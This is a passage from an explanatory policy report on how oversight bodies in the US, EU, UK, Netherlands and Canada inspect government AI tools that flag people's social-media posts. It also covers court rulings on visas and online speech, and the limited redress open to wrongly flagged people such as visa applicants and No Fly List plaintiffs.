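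The appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, which the court decided in the president's favor on 29 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision allows presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies without giving a reason. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to protect the board in mid-November.

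The board's staff continue to publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they published a largely favourable report on foreign-intelligence surveillance, in which they warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as one member's opinion. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a staff report that criticises how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. The staff concluded that the ranking process lacks rigour and has little influence on where the FBI sends its resources. One member and a staff can still find faults, but they seem less likely to confront a president who can dismiss that member.

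The DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and reviews policies. On 21 March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's staff, which ProPublica reports froze about 600 investigations. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quotes the department as saying that this office and two others "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations," but inspectors must be able to slow down operations if they are to impose consequences.

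DHS later restored part of the office. Court records summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* show that about 40 people worked there by early 2026, down from 147 in January 2025. The office directly investigated 3 per cent of the complaints it received, compared with a historical rate of 20 per cent. It now accepts complaints only in English and through an online form, whereas it used to accept ten other languages. A DHS spokesperson, quoted in an NPR story that Michigan Public (2025) republished, said the office efficiently performs "all legally required functions".

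Internal reviewers can find problems when they have time and support. In 2024 the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, reviewed Hurricane Score and found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. His team ran more tests, found no demographic bias, and got ICE to agree to continue testing.

### Airline passengers in the European Union

European courts have gone further than OMB by limiting how the software itself may work. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a police unit in each member state. The unit checks the records against watchlists and criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-817/19, in June 2022.

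The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Officials must set the criteria in advance, and the criteria must be specific, must not discriminate, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The court barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The court gave a second reason, which applies even to a classifier that might seem to satisfy this rule because its weights stay fixed until somebody approves a new version. If nobody can explain why a program picked out a particular passenger, the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. A short list of criteria or a linear score with a few weights could meet that objection much more easily than a random forest of several hundred trees or a large language model.

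An officer must also review every match individually before the unit passes it on. The court had figures showing why this is needed. In 2018 and 2019, officers rejected at least five out of every six automated matches they reviewed. Precision was therefore at most about 17 per cent, and perhaps much lower, because an officer's decision to pass on a match does not prove that the passenger had done anything wrong. The figure also combines watchlist matches with matches against the criteria, and a watchlist match can fail because two people have the same name.

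Under the ruling, the police unit must keep records that let a data protection officer and a national supervisory authority check whether the processing was lawful. In a legal challenge, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at stake. This arrangement is strong by Bovens's definition because the forum can see the reasons for a flag and declare the processing unlawful.

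### The EU AI Act and the Strasbourg court

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use a language model to score political posts, and the Act would not require it to test or register the model. If a police force used the same model for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply.

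Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Other police and border uses, including many risk assessments of individuals, count as high-risk. Agencies will have to register them, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act as passed also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

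Intelligence services in most of Europe have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021, the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's former system, which the Snowden documents had exposed, violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

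The judges divided bulk interception into stages: initial collection, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and retention or sharing of the results. They required safeguards at each stage, because the intrusion grows as the process focuses on individuals. Britain failed in three ways. A government minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. The applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use. And analysts did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address.

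The court was also unconvinced that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, so a service cannot avoid supervision by searching only metadata. The ruling is limited in how far it applies to social media, because it concerned intercepted communications and much of the monitoring described here uses posts that anyone can read.

### Inspectors with access to classified systems

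Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have expert bodies that can examine classified systems. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads a team of senior judges and inspectors. Under a 2016 law, one of the judges must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them, and the inspectors check how the agencies use them.

Judges have less say over public posts. A law passed in 2024 created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. That expectation depends partly on whether they made the information public themselves. A judge approves a category of such data, and the agency can then authorise individual datasets within it. The agencies had argued that the older procedure made it too hard to use such data to train machine-learning models.

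The commissioner's office has shown that closed inspection can have consequences. In 2019 MI5 told the office that it had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. The commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, called MI5's handling "undoubtedly unlawful" and required improvements before he would be satisfied that new warrants were safe to approve. But a tribunal later found serious failings going back to late 2014, which inspectors with full legal access had missed for years. An inspector who sees mainly what an agency chooses to present can easily overlook a database or program that nobody mentions.

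The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) can reduce that risk because it has direct access to the services' computer systems and can search them itself. It has also examined tools very similar to those ICE and CBP buy. In a 2022 report on automated searches of open sources, it found that commercial tools gave the two Dutch services access to enormous amounts of personal data, including data from leaks. The legal rules had been written with simpler online searches in mind, and CTIVD concluded that they did not protect people well enough when a tool searched so much publicly available data at once.

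CTIVD mostly makes recommendations, but it can sometimes give orders. When it decided a complaint by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom in 2022, it ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets. A temporary law in force since July 2024 lets it halt certain operations, and the services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine any federal body that does national security work, so it can follow information from a spy agency to a border officer, which a watchdog for a single department cannot do. NSIRA reviewed how the Canada Border Services Agency selects air passengers for closer examination, partly by matching their records against "scenarios", or sets of supposed warning signs. The border agency had not consistently shown why those signs indicated a threat. NSIRA found that this created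 a risk of discrimination, and that poor record-keeping made the choices hard to verify. The scenarios were rules written by people, so the case also shows that software can rest on unsupported assumptions even when it is easy to read.

The table compares these bodies with the American ones.

| Body | What it can see | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Classified records and systems | Judges can refuse a warrant |
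| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Classified systems, by direct search | Recommendations, and binding orders in some cases |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Classified records across government, except cabinet secrets | Recommendations |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Classified counterterrorism records | Recommendations, at present from one member and staff |
| DHS civil rights office (US) | The department's own records | Recommendations to the department |
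| OMB (US) | What agencies report about their tools | Agencies must stop using tools that break its rules |

OMB's rules require agencies to stop using software that fails to comply, which on paper is one of the strongest powers in the table. But OMB depends on the agencies' own reports, and several DHS tools stayed in use after the April 2026 deadline with no public record of the required safeguards. A body that can only make recommendations may achieve more if it can inspect systems itself and the agency expects a parliament or the press to take up its findings.

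None of these inspections has produced a published error rate for a classifier that sorts social-media posts. An inspector with CTIVD's access could produce one by sampling flagged and unflagged people. Auditors usually check whether an agency had permission to collect the data and followed its own procedures, but a program can pass both checks even if most of its flags are wrong.

### Contracts and trade secrets

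Private companies supply much of this software and have their own reasons to keep it secret. A rival that saw the code or training data could copy a vendor's methods. Just Security notes that agencies' contracts tend to require little openness about the analysis vendors sell them. ICE did not even know all the databases that GOST searched.

An inspector can still measure errors without the code. OMB tells agencies that lack access to a vendor's model to send it test questions and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results. The first method is safer because a vendor that receives the test posts could adjust its software to do well on them. The agency should therefore use new posts each time and keep the correct answers to itself. Neither method would show who labelled the training examples or why the program links a certain word with violence. For that, the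 contract has to give inspectors access to the records, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary.

An agency has the most power to demand such terms before it signs. Under M-25-22, a companion OMB memorandum on buying AI, agencies should decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI. The memorandum applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025 and excludes national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. ICE gave Amivero its social-media monitoring order on 22 September 2025 and bought Tangles and Webloc the same month, so the rules came too late for all three.

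### When the developer sets the limits

AI developers also restrict what customers may do with their models, and in early 2026 such restrictions led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

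The department said that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The second point has force because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, who could change the company's limits next year.

Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and ICE's Webloc is an example. A capable model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. On this view, "all lawful purposes" would permit a lot that most people would call mass surveillance.

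A developer's terms are a poor substitute for inspection. The developer may be unable to see how an agency uses its model on a classified network, and it has no right to examine the people whom the agency flagged. Its main sanction is to withdraw, but the agency can then turn to a competitor. In this dispute, only the supplier that had set a limit faced consequences. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Trump's order, and soon afterwards added wording to restrict domestic surveillance.

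### The case for secrecy

Agencies have good reasons to keep some details from the public, and they cannot undo a disclosure. Anyone who knew the words on ICE's list could write a threat without them, and a smuggler who knew the passenger criteria could book a different route. Publishing the names of watched accounts would warn their owners and could expose an informant.

Closed inspection meets most of these concerns, because inspectors with security clearance can see the word list while the public sees only their conclusions. David Anderson reviewed British bulk powers this way. He publicly criticised the agencies for having hardly tried to measure the failures of bulk interception, and his criticism revealed nothing useful to terrorists.

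Blanket secrecy is harder to defend. CBP used its standard paragraph about sensitive information even for CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers that anyone could download, even though DHS had described the app's AI in a public privacy assessment several months earlier. Knowing that a tool exists, what it is for, who sells it and when it was last independently tested would rarely help anyone evade it. Mackler proposes independent auditing because DHS now decides for itself how much scrutiny its systems get. An outside auditor could read the whole file and decide which parts the department may keep secret.

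## How can a wrongly flagged person find out and put it right?

An auditor can find that 99 of every 100 flags are wrong without telling any of the 99 people affected. Each of them also needs redress, which means a way to learn of the flag, contest it and undo its consequences.

Suppose a US consular officer refuses Sami Haddad a visa after reading 20 flagged posts, one of them written by another man with the same name. Secrecy can prevent Sami from getting any of the things he needs to put this right: notice of the flag, the reasons for it, access to the data, a hearing before someone independent, a correction in every database that received the flag, and perhaps compensation.

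### Six places to get stuck

People can't contest a flag they don't know about. When an officer finds an applicant inadmissible, US immigration law normally requires the officer to name the legal provision, but there is an exception for criminal and security grounds. Sami could therefore be entitled to less explanation if he were found inadmissible as a suspected terrorist than if he were found unable to support himself. The State Department can also revoke a visa without telling its holder. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that officials recommended a "silent" revocation of Rumeysa Ozturk's visa. A senior official approved it on 21 March 2025, and ICE agents arrested her four days later.

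When a consulate refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, it cited only the number of a statute, which explained little. She had to sue to learn that the officer believed her husband belonged to the gang MS-13, partly because of his tattoos. Her husband denied it, and a gang expert had found no link between the tattoos and any gang. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that Muñoz had no constitutional right to a fuller explanation.

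If Sami could see the data, he would quickly notice the namesake's post and any mistranslation of his own posts. The US Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask to see and amend records about themselves, but Sami is neither, and agencies can exempt law-enforcement files. Anyone in the world can make a freedom-of-information request, but an agency can withhold whatever would reveal its investigative techniques.

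An independent hearing is harder still to get, because American courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. The statute on visa revocations also bars court review, except in deportation proceedings based solely on the revocation. A student whose visa is revoked while visiting family abroad can't use that exception, because there are no deportation proceedings.

A wrong flag has to be corrected in every system it was copied to. ICE's visa investigators copied what they learned from GOST into two other systems, and an applicant who does not know this cannot ask for a correction there.

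Compensation usually requires proof that the flag caused a loss, and that proof is in the secret file. Officials may also be immune. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed several Muslim men to seek damages from FBI agents personally. The men said they had refused to become informants and the agents had retaliated by putting or keeping them on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the agents were immune.

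### The traveller redress programme

Since 2007 DHS has run the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program for people whom officials repeatedly stop, question or keep off flights. Applicants send in identity documents, and staff check them against government records. An applicant who was confused with someone on a watchlist gets a number to enter when booking, so that screening software can tell the two apart. The government has said in court that about 98 per cent of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. So for most applicants the problem is mistaken identity, which staff can fix without revealing secret information.

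This procedure does less for people who really are on a list. Until 2015, the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were listed. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that this violated the right to due process, and the government changed the procedure. Citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can now learn whether they are on the No Fly List, and some receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. The head of the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, makes the final decision on whether they stay on the list, and a court can review it. An appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence.

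Foreigners have no right to the same confirmation, and neither do people on the larger watchlist whom officers search but allow to fly. The programme does not reopen visa refusals, so it could not get Sami his visa.

### A form filled in backwards

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because she was on the No Fly List. They released her, and she flew to Malaysia the next day. The State Department then revoked her visa. When she asked for redress, she got a letter that did not say whether she was on any list.

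Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government fought the case for years, invoking state secrets. The trial in December 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had misread a form in 2004. The form told agents to tick the lists a person should *not* go on, and he had done the opposite. He discovered the mistake when her lawyers questioned him, almost nine years after making it. The government conceded that she posed no threat.

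Judge William Alsup compared an entry in such a database to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to search several named databases, including ones it used to share records with Canada and Australia, and to remove or correct every entry that came from the form. This is the fullest correction in any of the watchlist cases described here, but it did not restore her visa. The State Department had refused her later applications on a terrorism ground, and Alsup did not overturn those refusals.

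A person made this mistake, not a classifier, but a classifier's output can spread through the same databases. Ibrahim's lawyers found the cause only because they could question the person responsible. If a classifier had flagged her, they would have needed the posts, the score and the version of the software, and an agency may not have kept these.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, got off the No Fly List without learning why he had been on it. He says FBI agents told him about the listing while he was abroad and offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list, and it later promised not to relist him based on "currently available information". It argued that this ended the case.

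In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had not shown that it would not put Fikre back on the list, since nobody outside the government knew what he had done to get there. If he had been listed for attending a particular mosque, he might attend it again and be relisted. The court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. The same reasoning could help someone who sues over a flag that the agency then quietly deletes, but only if that person has found out about the flag.

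### Complaining without proof

In Britain, people can complain about surveillance to a court called the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for free, and it does not expect them to prove that an agency watched them. The tribunal can demand secret files, cancel warrants, award compensation and order an agency to destroy records. In 2022 it awarded about £229,000 to Kate Wilson, an activist whom an undercover police officer had deceived into a relationship.

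When a complaint fails, the tribunal usually tells the person only that it has made no determination in their favour. This can mean that nobody watched them or that somebody watched them lawfully. By the end of 2012 the tribunal had upheld only about ten of roughly 1,500 complaints. This low rate is weak evidence of bias towards the agencies, because people can complain on suspicion alone and most may never have been under surveillance. But an outsider cannot tell how many of the other complaints deserved to succeed.

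The tribunal itself has confused two organisations. In June 2015 it announced that GCHQ had kept an Egyptian rights group's communications for too long. Nine days later it said the communications were actually Amnesty International's.

In Germany, an intelligence service that has intercepted someone's communications must notify that person after the operation ends, even if they haven't complained, unless this would endanger the operation's purpose or harm the country. An independent commission must consent to any delay of more than 12 months. The service can avoid notifying the person permanently only if, after five years, the commission unanimously finds that the reasons for secrecy still apply and almost certainly always will. These rules concern intercepted communications, so they would not cover a program that scores public posts.

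The table compares the British and German arrangements with the American programme.

| Step | US traveller programme | UK tribunal | German notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only of the No Fly List, and only to citizens and permanent residents | Usually only if the complaint succeeds | Yes, after the operation |
| Reasons | An unclassified summary, if possible | Some, if the complaint succeeds | Few |
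| Access to the data | No | The judges see it, not the person | No |
| Independent hearing | Only in court afterwards | Yes | In court, after notice |
| Correction | Yes, in the watchlist | Can order destruction of records | Needs a separate claim |
| Compensation | No | Yes | Needs a separate claim |

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted both European approaches. In *Big Brother Watch* it said that a remedy anyone can use without first being notified may even offer better guarantees in cases of bulk interception. Such a remedy suits people who already suspect something, but Sami would be more likely to blame his bank statements for the refusal and would not think to complain about a classifier.

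### Three rulings about opinions

Three recent American rulings have gone against the government over visas and online speech. None of them turned on a misread post.

The first ruling came from William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts. Young (2025), in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, found that the State Department and DHS had deliberately acted to frighten noncitizen academics out of speaking and assembling. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens.

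The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Young's findings and repeated his account of how officials chose their targets. ICE analysts received about 5,000 names, most from the Canary Mission website. They normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but with so many names this time, they reported only on people who had taken part in protests. Fewer than 5 per cent of the names led to a report. Nobody had told the analysts what "supporting" a terrorist organisation meant, and the State Department official who recommended action had no guidance on the meaning of antisemitism. Young called the process "essentially frictionless" because officials approved almost every name the analysts referred.

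That official, John Armstrong, warned the court about mistakes in the other direction, saying, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." But Young found that none of the reports on the five students and residents whose arrests were at issue in the case relied on violence or material support for terrorists.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He also allowed noncitizens who had belonged to either of the academic associations in the case to challenge in court any later change to their immigration status, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The judge would presume that the change was retaliation, and the government could not deport them in the meantime. The government, which holds the records, would have to rebut that presumption with clear and convincing evidence, for instance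 of a recent criminal conviction or another appropriate reason, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. But the ruling gave this protection only to the associations' members, and the appeals court has suspended it, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. As of late November, both sides had filed their briefs and were waiting for a date for oral argument.

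The second ruling, in July 2026, concerned people who study or moderate online content. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined a State Department policy against foreigners whom it considers complicit in "censorship" of Americans. Consular officers had orders to search applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work such as fact-checking or content moderation. In December 2025 the department publicly named five people, including Imran Ahmed, a U.S. permanent resident who runs a group that researches online hate. Ahmed had no advance notice that the secretary of state had found him deportable. The court suspended the policy because it probably violates the First Amendment, but has not yet made a final decision.

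In August the California court went further and ruled on the statutes themselves. The plaintiffs were Stanford University's student newspaper and "Jane Doe", a former student who had accused Israel of genocide online and had a profile on Canary Mission. The court held that the government may not use the secretary of state's powers to make someone deportable on foreign-policy grounds, or to revoke a visa at his discretion, against speech that the First Amendment protects. It also found both powers too vague when officials use them against such speech. The department's manual allows revocation for "derogatory information" but does not define the term, so a visa holder cannot know what to avoid posting.

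The court declared what the law is but issued no injunction. Under the immigration statute, only the Supreme Court can block the deportation power. An order protecting Jane Doe's visa might have required her to reveal her name to the officials she feared. The government appealed on 18 October, and the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* reports.

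A perfectly accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome of any of the three cases, because they concerned punishment for protected speech. Ozturk did co-write the essay, Jane Doe did post the criticism, and Ahmed does campaign against online hate.

The rulings therefore offer little to someone a program has misjudged. If officials revoked a student's visa over a death threat posted by someone with the same name, the student could not rely on free speech, because the First Amendment does not protect real threats. The student would need the file to show who wrote the post. Sami, applying from Tunis, is even worse off, because the California plaintiffs won without challenging the government's power to keep people out of the country.

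### When fear counts as an injury

A person suing in an American court must have standing before the court will consider whether a programme is lawful. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that the government caused and that a ruling could remedy. Someone who only suspects that a classifier has flagged them usually cannot show that injury, and the agency will not confirm the flag.

The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the NSA to collect foreigners' communications. Some had spent money travelling to meet their contacts in person instead of phoning them. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because they could not show that the NSA would intercept their own calls. It added that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative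 harm. The Court had already held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that the mere existence of an army surveillance programme did not injure people who felt inhibited by it.

In the recent cases, the plaintiffs got past these decisions by showing that their fear was well founded and had changed their behavior. Jane Doe had stopped going to protests and closed her main social-media account. She still showed support for the Palestinian cause in public only by wearing watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off. At the student newspaper, noncitizen writers had resigned, refused assignments or asked editors to delete old articles.

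The government objected that it had taken few such actions lately, so the risk to the plaintiffs was speculative. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that noncitizen students had largely stopped saying the things that led to the earlier arrests. Punishments may have fallen because officials lost interest or because the threat worked. The court had good evidence for the second explanation, since the government had accepted the facts about the students' silence and would not rule out further action over protected speech.

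An organisation can also sue over its own losses. The technology researchers' coalition suspended its events in the United States and split its annual meeting between two countries, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Members asked it to take their names off its website. The government cited *Clapper* and called their fear subjective. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that officials had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and warned others in the field to "reverse course". The court also distinguished the coalition's spending, which kept its existing work going, from money spent opposing a policy.

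In all these cases, officials had made public threats and carried some of them out. Jane Doe could also read her own profile on the website that supplied most of the names, so she had a kind of notice. A classifier that quietly lowers an applicant's chances leaves no comparable evidence. People can sue more easily when a government threatens them openly, and those flagged without being told are the least likely to get into court.

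The United Automobile Workers and two other unions have a pending case that may test this, because it challenges the monitoring itself. UAW alleges that members have withdrawn from leadership roles, stayed out of union elections and deleted their accounts, and that some workers have decided not to join. The unions want the court to stop the monitoring and to bar officials from unlawfully using the posts they have already collected. If the unions establish standing, they may be able to demand documents about what the software does.

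### Better redress, and the objections to it

An agency could tell people after a delay that they had been flagged. The agency might object that this would alert a real plotter, and that a series of notices could reveal what the software looks for. An independent body could allow longer delays in such cases, as in Germany. American law has a similar rule for criminal wiretaps. The people named in a wiretap order normally receive notice within 90 days of the order's end, unless a judge postpones the notice.

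The number of notices is a harder problem. The visa agency with 15,000 flags a month would write mostly to harmless people, many of whom might stop posting about politics once they knew an official had read their posts. The agency could send notices only for flags that led to something, such as a refusal, an interview or an entry in another database, and delete the other flags. If it sent all 15,000 notices, one person in 20 asked for a review and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 750 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs.

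Security-cleared advocates could argue for people who cannot see the evidence against them, as they do in some national security cases in Britain and Canada. The advocate reads the secret file and challenges it, but after reading it generally cannot discuss the case with the client without permission. Critics say this defeats the purpose of having an advocate. Sami's advocate might read the post about bombing an airport at nine o'clock, but could not ask him without permission whether he meant a video game.

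In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial must know enough about the allegations against them to give their advocates effective instructions. An agency can usually disclose more than this when the evidence is public posts. Sami wrote the words himself, so showing them to him reveals only that somebody read them. The advocate could then concentrate on material there is more reason to keep secret, such as the threshold or an informant's report.

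Flags could also expire automatically. If the agency kept every flag, and each concerned a different person, it would have flags on 1.8 million people after ten years. With a 12-month limit, it would never have flags on more than 180,000. Expiry would help even people who never find out they were flagged. A patient attacker could wait a year for a flag to expire, so officers could be allowed to renew flags, but only by recording new evidence, since otherwise renewal would become a habit. Running the same program again on the same posts should not count as new evidence.

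Finally, an agency could send corrections to everyone who received the flag. EU law on police data already requires an authority that corrects a record to notify the recipients. An agency can give each flag a number, log where it goes and ask recipients to confirm the correction, even if it cannot control copies held by foreign partners or pasted into old reports. The Ibrahim order shows that a government can trace one mistake through many databases when a judge requires it.

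Deleting the flag everywhere would still leave Sami's posts online, so the classifier could flag him again the next month. The agency therefore has to keep a record that a reviewer cleared those posts, though Sami, as an innocent man, might reasonably dislike being on file. The record could be limited to the posts' identification numbers and the decision, with a ban on using it for anything else. DHS already does something similar with travellers' redress numbers, which work only because the department keeps a record of each person it cleared.
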